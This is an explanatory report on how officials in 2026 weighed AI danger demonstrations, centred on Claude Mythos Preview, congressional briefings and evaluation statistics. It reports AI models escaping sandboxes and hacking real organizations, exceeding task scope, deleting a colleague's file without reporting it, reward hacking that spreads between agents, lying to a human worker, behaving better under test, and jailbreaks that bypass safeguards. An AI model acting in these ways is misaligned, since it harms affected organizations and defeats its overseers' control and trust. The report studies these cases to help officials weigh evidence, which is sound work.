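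Officials also couldn't judge whether the answers were accurate. CivAI said that independent biologists and virologists had found them "by and large correct". Google said it could not verify the answers without seeing the research, and Anthropic had previously tested the model in question and judged it to be below the company's danger threshold. CivAI, Google and Anthropic all had an interest in whether the answers were judged accurate. *TIME*'s reporter admitted being unable to confirm that the instructions would work.

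Even so, the visit seems to have done some good, because staff who had heard only that the safeguards worked learned of cases where the safeguards had failed. One might hope for this benefit from competition between interested parties, but it depended on CivAI happening to visit the same office.

### House members question the models

When House members questioned jailbroken models on 22 April 2026, the Homeland Security researchers chose the models and the setting but let the members ask their own questions. The researchers also hid the models' names, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, so staff could not easily repeat the questions afterwards or find out how the original versions would have answered.

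Members came out alarmed. "It's really scary," said August Pfluger of Texas, who added that AI was supposed to have guardrails. He may have learned that people can remove them, which is true and important. He could have learned this from a one-page memo, but he might have paid less attention to it.

Some of the alarm predated the jailbreak demonstration. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reproduces a news report on a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable held six days before it, where Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". At the same meeting, Eric Burlison of Missouri was impressed by how one panelist's company used AI to speed up its factories, and called it the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had seen.

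A later test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, avoided some of the April session's weaknesses. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the office's investigators were able to plan attacks with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. These were well-known products with their safeguards in place, so officials can learn more from the result about the systems their constituents use. The office also has no model to sell. But officials still need to know how many attempts the investigators made.

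### How an anecdote travelled

After the April session, Andrew Garbarino told reporters about the model that had answered his kidnapping question in under three seconds. A similar story appeared two months later, after Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to his committee.

| Account, 2026 | Model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| April news report reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee | An unnamed model at the government researchers' session | Under 3 seconds |
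| Punchbowl News, 26 June, as quoted by Raw Story | "One unspecified model" | 30 seconds |
| Raw Story's own introduction to that quotation, 26 June | Anthropic's "latest technology" | 30 seconds |

Punchbowl News interviewed Garbarino, and Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) quotes a sentence from Punchbowl's article. The sentence doesn't name the model, the presenter or the occasion, but Raw Story introduces it as describing something Anthropic demonstrated and puts the kidnapping plan in its headline.

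Other accounts of the interview do not support that. The House Homeland Security Committee published Garbarino's own description of the Mythos demonstration, which mentions the bank but not a kidnapping and lists the April session as a separate event. The News International also describes the bank demonstration without mentioning a kidnapping.

The two stories may have the same origin, with the time growing tenfold in the retelling. Or Garbarino may have seen two different models answer similar questions, in April or on another occasion. The quoted sentence fits either explanation, so it would be wrong either to treat the stories as one or to count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

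Which model was shown matters much more than whether it took three seconds or thirty, since either is fast. In April, government researchers showed what happens after someone removes a model's safeguards. A reader of Raw Story would instead conclude that a leading company's newest model had produced a kidnapping plan while the company was presenting the model. Those would be very different risks, calling for different policies.

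"An AI planned a kidnapping" is easy to remember and to repeat without the conditions under which it happened. A legislator who hears it third-hand won't know to ask about them.

### A planned briefing and an unplanned incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that Sam Altman would visit Washington the following week to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next family of models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reports that part of the meetings would cover the models' effects on work, where Lehane expected "some really interesting capabilities."

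The government was drafting a process for safety reviews of new models at the time, and expected to finish within weeks. In June, export controls had already led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request before releasing them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was in Washington that week to promote his own plan for a regulator.

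Altman's audience was therefore about to write the rules for the products he planned to describe. The briefing was closer to a drug company's visit to the agency that approves its drug than to a visit to a doctor. Officials did need to know about upcoming models, since rules written for last year's might fit them badly. But OpenAI had chosen the topic, and a briefing on productivity would not tell officials much about how the models might fail.

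That Tuesday, OpenAI also disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a sandbox, a closed-off testing environment. Without human direction, they had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company called the incident "unprecedented".

Two days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were due to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the means to carry out such orders, and could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

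The sponsors had very probably done most of the work on the bill before the incident. The bill came out two days after the incident with detailed thresholds, a sponsor from each party and the support of two advocacy groups, which would be a lot to arrange in that time. Moran had also introduced another bill on incident reporting the month before. The incident gave the sponsors a strong argument and a much larger audience, and Lieu cited it along with the White House's recent restrictions on models.

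The incident may have influenced other lawmakers more. Politico reports that it spurred members to push for mandatory testing and incident reports. They had good reason to take it more seriously than a demonstration, because nobody had staged it to persuade them. It was evidence about how well a leading company contained its models in practice, which a presenter can't easily show. But it was a single case, and officials would need to know how many similar tests had ended without an escape. OpenAI also chose how to describe it.

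By September the bill was still pending. Its sponsor, Lieu, and House Speaker Johnson, who could help bring it to a vote, had hosted Altman's dinner together in 2023. Lieu was campaigning for a kill switch, while Johnson, according to Solender, had given no sign of planning a broad effort to regulate AI. Lieu had already been worried in 2023, when he introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Both men had watched ChatGPT write a bill about a post office, but this did not lead them to the same policy.

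### Alarm without a demonstration

In September 2026, Congress reacted at least as strongly to a warning without a demonstration. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, posted that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, and Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI.

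Coxon had given up his shares in the company to speak out, which made his sincerity hard to doubt. That and the employees' posts are evidence of what he and others in the company believed, but not direct evidence that they are right. Members had also spent months hearing about Mythos, jailbroken models and the July incident, so earlier demonstrations may have made them more willing to listen. Their statements do not show how much each of these influenced them.

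The alarm had little immediate effect on the legislative calendar. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. Moran, who sponsored the kill switch bill, still asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Garbarino had said in June, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is."

Some officials were not alarmed. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This member still supported a special committee on AI, partly so their own staff would not have to learn the subject.

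### Why danger demonstrations leave some experts unmoved

A better demonstration might not have persuaded that member either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who considers human extinction from AI a serious risk, argues that concrete demonstrations often fail to persuade optimists who understand the technology. They can examine the code and training data behind any alarming behaviour and conclude that the system was bound to behave that way, so the behaviour doesn't surprise them and they see no reason to change their minds.

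This can be rational. An expert who already knew that a model without safeguards will answer almost any question would have expected the April session to go as it did whether or not advanced AI threatens humanity. For that expert, the session has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence either way on the larger claim. A member who had believed that nobody could remove the safeguards learned mainly about safeguards.

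Byrnes adds that a result can seem obvious only in hindsight. A presenter could check for this by asking the audience to write down their predictions before the system runs.

He also thinks optimists disagree with him for different reasons. Some misjudge how AI systems behave, and a demonstration may correct them. Others trust that nobody would be foolish enough to run a dangerous system, or that managers and governments would step in. No safe demonstration can prove this second group wrong, because their confidence is in people. He suggests telling experts candidly when a demonstration is meant for someone else.

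One reply is that the demonstrations so far have been too weak. Someone who understands the chemistry of gunpowder and the design of a pistol might still laugh at the idea that so small an object could hurt them from a distance, until they see it shoot an apple off an outstretched hand. Byrnes accepts that such a demonstration persuades some people. Another reply is that the effect depends on what sceptics doubt. Showing what AI can do may persuade people who doubt its abilities, and many did change their minds after ChatGPT, but it won't persuade those who expect humans to stay in control.

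An optimist who replied to Byrnes largely accepted his description and would reconsider if dangerous behaviour arose naturally, but was unimpressed by experiments in which researchers give an AI a goal and it pursues that goal. The optimist also objected that proof of a danger is not an argument for any particular law, and that many proposed laws could make things worse.

The July incident came closer to meeting these demands than any staged demonstration, because it happened outside a presentation and exposed a company's failure to contain its own models, but informed people could still disagree about it. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent testing failures at leading AI companies on faulty test environments and rejects the idea that the models outsmarted the people overseeing them. Thallam argues that security standards already several years old could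 have prevented these faults.

Thallam nonetheless suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents, which the kill switch bill would also do. Similarly, Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told the April roundtable that he didn't think AI would kill us, but in the same answer urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Advocates of those policies may not need to change such people's beliefs about extinction.

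## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: one case from announcement to policy

Much of the alarm in Congress in 2026 concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and declined to release to the public. The public record is better for this model than for most demonstrations because Anthropic published part of its evidence, officials told reporters what they thought of a live session, and a British government laboratory ran its own tests. Within ten weeks of the announcement, the US government had restricted the model's successors.

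| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | An accidental leak reveals that the model exists |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it to selected organizations; the Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair warn bank heads |
| April | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its first tests |
| Late April | Anthropic and OpenAI brief House Homeland Security staff |
| 13 May | Anthropic demonstrates the model to committee members; the British institute reports stronger results for a newer version |
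| 2 June | The president signs an executive order on advanced AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both |
| 26 June | The department lets some US organizations use Mythos 5; Garbarino's account of the demonstration appears |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
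| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals |

### The first five weeks

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before criminals had similar tools.

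Anthropic said it had briefed senior US officials before the launch, including people at CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The article's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met with the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in town for another meeting. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the session, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called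 it "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with the government. That is an inference, though the shared date makes it likely. If it is right, the company's own account was enough to prompt the meeting before the British institute had published any results.

Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their latest models. The topics included threats to critical infrastructure and Chinese efforts to copy American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. In the same week, members of the committee put questions to jailbroken models that government researchers had brought.

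### Three accounts of one demonstration

Anthropic's Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra led the live session on 13 May, CyberScoop reports. Graham was on the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, and Tilstra was on its national security policy team.

Attendees described the demonstration differently. A committee aide told reporters that members watched the model "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". Representative Lou Correa said that day that the presenters had shown "how to break into my bank account", and that after finding a weakness in the code "they would be able to break in and steal" (Nickel and Miller, 2026, *New era of cyber threats*, Politico). Six weeks later, Garbarino said Anthropic had told the model to empty a bank's accounts "and then it went and did it".

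Those could all be loose descriptions of the same events, but explaining how a theft would work demonstrates much less capability than carrying one out, even against a replica. Outsiders have no recording or technical description that would show which happened.

The conclusions attendees reported were mostly about who should have the model. The aide concluded that federal agencies needed access to the most advanced American systems. Representative James Walkinshaw wanted state and local governments and the owners of critical infrastructure to have such tools. Garbarino thought CISA should run the model on government networks, and asked when China would catch up. Another attendee told CyberScoop that members had focused on keeping America's lead in computing power.

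Wanting access to a tool that finds flaws is reasonable, because somebody has to fix them. People were already arguing for access before the demonstration. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported on 21 April that CISA lacked access while other agencies were using the model, and Anthropic had offered in its announcement to work with government. The aide said that the session had "reinforced the urgency" of access, which suggests that the aide already held this view. GovExec reports that members also asked about a dispute in which the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had a commercial and legal interest in how members answered the access question.

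By June, Garbarino was worried about much more than banks. According to Raw Story, he told Punchbowl News that someone at home might "turn off this gas pipeline" or raise the chlorine in a town's water, and that 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on.

### What people outside the room could check

Anthropic did publish a good deal of detail. The three examples in its announcement were real flaws in OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and Linux. The programs' maintainers had fixed them, and any competent programmer could inspect the repairs. In the technical report, Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge limits. They write that the FFmpeg flaw, which automated tests had missed five million times, was not critical and would be hard to turn into an attack. In another program, which keeps a cloud service's customers separate from one another, the model found a flaw but couldn't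 build a working attack from it.

These examples were a tiny fraction of the flaws Anthropic said it had found. More than 99% were still unfixed in April, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and even a small edit to the document changes the hash. Once Anthropic releases a document, readers can confirm that it existed in that form in April, so the company can't invent a discovery afterwards. Until the release, readers can't judge whether the flaw is serious, and even then the hashes don't show how many findings turned out to be worthless.

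The main support for the total of "thousands" of serious flaws was a check by contractors Anthropic had hired. They reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But the company sent the most severe reports to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and agreement could be lower among the rest. Carlini and colleagues say their estimate of the total depends on the results holding up.

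In one test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, the model received a list of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and had to turn them into attacks. The test consisted of 250 trials, with the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections removed. Carlini and colleagues count 181 working attacks, which is 72% if they are describing the same trials. The previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, however, so the 72% measures how reliably the model could exploit two easily exploited flaws in a browser with reduced protections. The improvement over the previous model is much more informative than the rate itself.

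Another test had a lower success rate but is arguably more worrying. Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and it took complete control of ten fully patched targets, a success rate of about one in 700. A tool that succeeds so rarely would be useless to a customer for most jobs, but an attacker who can run it thousands of times needs only one success.

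### The case that Anthropic exaggerated

In April, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to panic. When Anthropic began selling a model from the same family in June, he argued in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had followed a routine of "scare, hype, release". By his account, Anthropic declared the model too dangerous, held hushed meetings in Washington, saw its valuation leap, and then added guardrails and started selling. He pointed out that several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI had also held back at first.

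Sceptics also had technical evidence. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely downloadable models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw "no evidence" that it found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes both cases.

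*Security expert* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports a similar view from an unnamed industry figure who had access to the model and took part in Project Glasswing. He said that some public statements "were exaggerated" and that nobody could simply command the model to hack into critical systems. He also worried that Anthropic's voluntary restrictions would become a rule for everyone, so he too had an interest in how officials saw the model.

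Other critics accepted that the model was dangerous but objected to the company's choice of partners. A post on Schneier on Security argued that fifty companies, however well chosen, can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) noted that the company had invited no labour union, civil society group or AI accountability organization. Both objections affect how far to trust claims about the model's abilities, because the main witnesses to those abilities were partners who had received free use of it.

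The facts fit Marcus's pattern, but they also fit a company that found a real danger and waited for better safeguards. Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class. In June it sold the public Fable 5, which blocks many security requests, and kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, restricted. Investors would value a company more highly after it built a remarkable model, whether or not it overstated the danger. The rise in valuation is therefore a good reason to want outside tests, but it does little to predict their results.

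AISLE's result is more relevant to discovery than to the whole claim. Recognising a flaw may be far easier than finding it, depending on how much code a model has to search. The curl result may also partly reflect how many flaws earlier AI tools had already helped remove from that program.

### What independent tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, chose its own tasks and reported failures as well as successes. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI describes expert-level puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

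A harder test simulated an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers rather than in those systems.

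On 13 May, the day of the House demonstration, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete that simulation. Epoch AI explains that the first tests had used an early version, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Confusion between these two versions led some people to conclude that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos.

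Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the tests do show beyond reasonable doubt that the model can complete such an attack.

It was unclear whether the model could do so against a well-defended network. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" how the model would fare against stronger defences. According to Anthropic's system card, an early version in a harder external test found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Garbarino's fears about pipelines and water plants had some basis, because a version of the model had completed the industrial simulation. But nobody had published a success rate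 for attacks on defended plants, and the members who attended on 13 May could not have learned one from a single session about a bank.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that the announcement had treated as one. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at turning known flaws into attacks, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this was also the ability that worried Anthropic most.

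The model's advantage in finding flaws was harder to measure. Across 21 prominent organizations, newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. But the partners had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, so Epoch AI reached no firm conclusion about discovery. It did think Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves a great deal of time for the human experts who must check each report.

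The Glasswing participant who called Mythos Preview "just a model" that codes better than its predecessors described it fairly accurately. The tests suggest that better coding was enough to make it dangerous to weakly defended networks.

### How much harm followed

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that within about six months, freely downloadable models would match the leading ones at finding software flaws. He expected that every ransomware gang would then be able to find and exploit flaws at minimal cost.

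Some sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe had followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which they considered about as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI answered in June that the version of Mythos Preview Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. AISI advised organizations to take basic precautions, such as installing security updates regularly and controlling access. Those steps should help most against the kind of attack AISI had tested, on weakly defended networks.

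The lack of a catastrophe by June can't settle who was right about Mythos Preview, because few people had access to it. And if Anthropic's partners fixed thousands of flaws before anyone could exploit them, the outcome would look much the same as if the danger had always been small.

Some harm came from a risk that the showcases had not emphasised. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the internet and hacked real organizations. One of the models was Mythos 5. The Office of Rep. Casar published a letter from lawmakers calling for hearings and a full investigation. The May demonstration showed what a model can do when someone directs it, which is little evidence of how well its developer can contain it.

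### The June export controls

The strongest government action in the case followed a different example, selected by someone other than Anthropic. On the evening of 11 June, two days after Fable 5 went on sale, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so Amazon's motive for calling was not obvious.

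The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented, since the department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export.

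Anthropic's reply resembled the sceptics' argument against it in April. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that the Amazon researchers had obtained one working demonstration of an attack, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same one. If so, the Amazon report was almost no evidence that the bypass had unlocked Mythos-level abilities. It did prove that someone could get past the safeguards, but Anthropic had never denied that this was possible.

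Anthropic ran those tests itself. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report, though she had received the report from Anthropic. But a person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated and shown a "lack of seriousness". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials had better evidence than the Amazon report. Some observers suspected that Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Defense Department had played a part in the decision.

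The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June, the department allowed a group of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured "alignment" with American interests. In October, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for three tiers of access to its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos.

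### Why nobody can isolate the demonstration's effect

The executive branch, not the people who watched the demonstration on 13 May, wrote the executive order of 2 June and imposed the controls of 12 June, and it had its own sources. Anthropic says it worked with several departments for ten weeks before 30 June as the government developed the order's approach, so that work began around 21 April, three weeks before the demonstration. Officials were already holding calls with technology and security executives in mid-April, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

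Members of Congress also learned about Mythos from several overlapping sources. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, briefed the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on the model. They may have learned what the agency found when it used Mythos, which would be better evidence than a company's presentation, but Senator Mark Warner would not give details. House members had press coverage from March onwards, the jailbroken models in April, and AISI's results on the day of the demonstration. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, spoke for Google's threat intelligence group at a subcommittee hearing on 4 June. Even that hearing is hard to attribute to the demonstration, since the subcommittee's chairman had not attended the demonstration.

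Comparing members who attended with those who did not would not solve the problem, because the two groups may have differed from the start and nobody appears to have recorded their beliefs beforehand. The most direct testimony available is Garbarino's statement that day that he wanted CISA to use the model "after seeing it". But this covers only his view of one agency's tools, and CISA's lack of access had already been in the news for three weeks.

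The demonstration's largest effect may have been indirect. An administration official told Axios in June that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Officials who believed that were bound to take a report of a bypass in Fable 5 more seriously than the same report about a rival's product. Anthropic had spent two months persuading Washington that its model was uniquely capable, using published tests, classified briefings and a live demonstration, and the British results largely supported that claim. The company then tried to persuade officials it had helped to alarm that this particular bypass was harmless.

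## How much weight a showcase should get

The same demonstration can be strong evidence on one question and nearly worthless on another. Before judging how convincing it was, an official should write down in one sentence what the presenter wants the audience to conclude.

### Name the claim

That sentence will usually claim that a system can do something (existence), does it with a certain frequency (rate), very rarely does harm (safety), or will have a particular effect on the world (consequence).

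| Claim | Example | Weight of one genuine, chosen case | What else an official needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | This model can break into a company's network | Close to proof | Confirmation that the case is genuine |
| Rate | It usually succeeds | Almost none | A full count of attempts and successes |
| Safety | It almost never goes beyond its instructions | Almost none if the run was clean | Many varied runs, some by people trying to make it fail |
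| Consequence | Criminals will use it to shut down hospitals | Little | Evidence about who will have it, what an attack costs and how good the defences are |

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In tests of safeguards against helping with biological weapons, attackers got past those of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, in 2.9% of single attempts. An official who watches one attempt will almost certainly see a refusal. But if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 24 attempts would have slightly better than even odds of getting through. Even then, a novice with good instructions might fail in the laboratory.

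### Four questions for the presenter

The most useful question to ask about a showcase is how many attempts, users or cases the example came from. If the presenter made one attempt at a task that someone else picked at random, the official should give the result the full weight of a random case. If the presenter has a complete count, the official should rely on the count, and the polished run adds almost nothing. If the presenter doesn't know or won't say, the example shows little more than that the result happened at least once. This is hard on an honest presenter who succeeded on the first try, but that presenter can offer to attempt a new task on the spot.

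A large denominator can also mislead if it includes cases where the failure could not have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three break-ins by Claude models, a rate of one in 47,000, and disclosed them in July. After a fourth case turned up, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million makes the models look some 2,500 times safer than three in 141,000, but the larger set included many records of work that had nothing to do with security.

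Officials should also ask what tools, safeguards and surroundings the system had. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. In another experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. An agency that plans to run agents in teams should therefore give little weight to a low cheating rate measured in agents working alone.

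Some settings make a task easier than it would be in real use. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes agents that solved test problems by finding information they would not have had in the situation the test was meant to imitate. Success of this kind is poor evidence of skill. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

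Other settings make a system look more dangerous than most customers would find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards used on public models were off. The 21% rate, which is uncertain by more than ten points in either direction, therefore should not be applied to an office assistant, but it should inform decisions about who may use the unrestricted version.

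Human help in a demonstration is easy to overlook. In 2023, OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The testers, whose group later became the nonprofit METR, explained that a researcher had operated the web browser on the model's instructions, but many people thought the model had hired the worker on its own. The episode is good evidence that the model could produce a plausible lie, but much weaker evidence that it could have completed the whole task alone. Help matters less if every customer will also have it, so officials should ask who helped, at which steps, and whether the same help will be available later.

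Finally, an official should ask to see the failures. A presenter who can describe the usual failure, the worst one and how the team found them has probably looked hard, so their claims about failure rates deserve more trust. "We haven't seen any" is a weak answer unless the presenter also says how many runs there were and how the team searched for failures. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its tests, and warns that its counts are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

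Examples of AI failures, like examples of successes, don't show how often AI fails unless the total number of uses is known. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which an automated classifier rated 121 (3.4%) severe. But nobody knows how many million uses these reports came from, and people rarely post about agents that follow instructions. The collection is useful for learning what can go wrong, and an official could bring several of its cases to the next demonstration and ask the presenter to try them.

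### Choosing one clean run from five

Gray Swan's tests of cheating show how much it can matter to know the rate of a behavior as well as an example of it. The company measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. Cheating rates for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

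Suppose that a developer runs a model on five randomly chosen tasks, and that the runs are independent.

| Model | Cheating rate | One random run is clean | At least one of five is clean | All five are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 96% | Nearly 100% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 66% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 49% | 97% | 3% |
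| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 37% | 90% | 0.7% |

Nine times out of ten, even the worst model would give its developer a clean run to show. If an official thinks the agent on the screen is equally likely to be GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, one clean run picked from five should raise the probability that it is Astra only from 50% to 53%. If the developer instead reports all five runs and all are clean, the probability should rise above 99%, even though the developer did the same work in both cases.

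Assuming that runs are independent overstates how much the audience can learn from repeating a demonstration. A model with an average cheating rate of 62.8% could cheat nearly every time in some scenarios and almost never in others, so the official should ask for different tasks rather than four more runs of the same one.

Gray Swan's figures deserve far more weight than a demo, but they have limits. Faisal reports that the 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios are fair. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private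 evaluations to AI developers.

The ranking also applies to only one hazard, and which model is safest depends on the hazard. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's at avoiding cheating, but they were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material an agent reads.

### A company figure with a denominator

Developers can produce good evidence about their own products. In November 2026, Fortune reported an analysis by the driverless taxi company Waymo of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it used data from all those miles rather than picking a few good rides.

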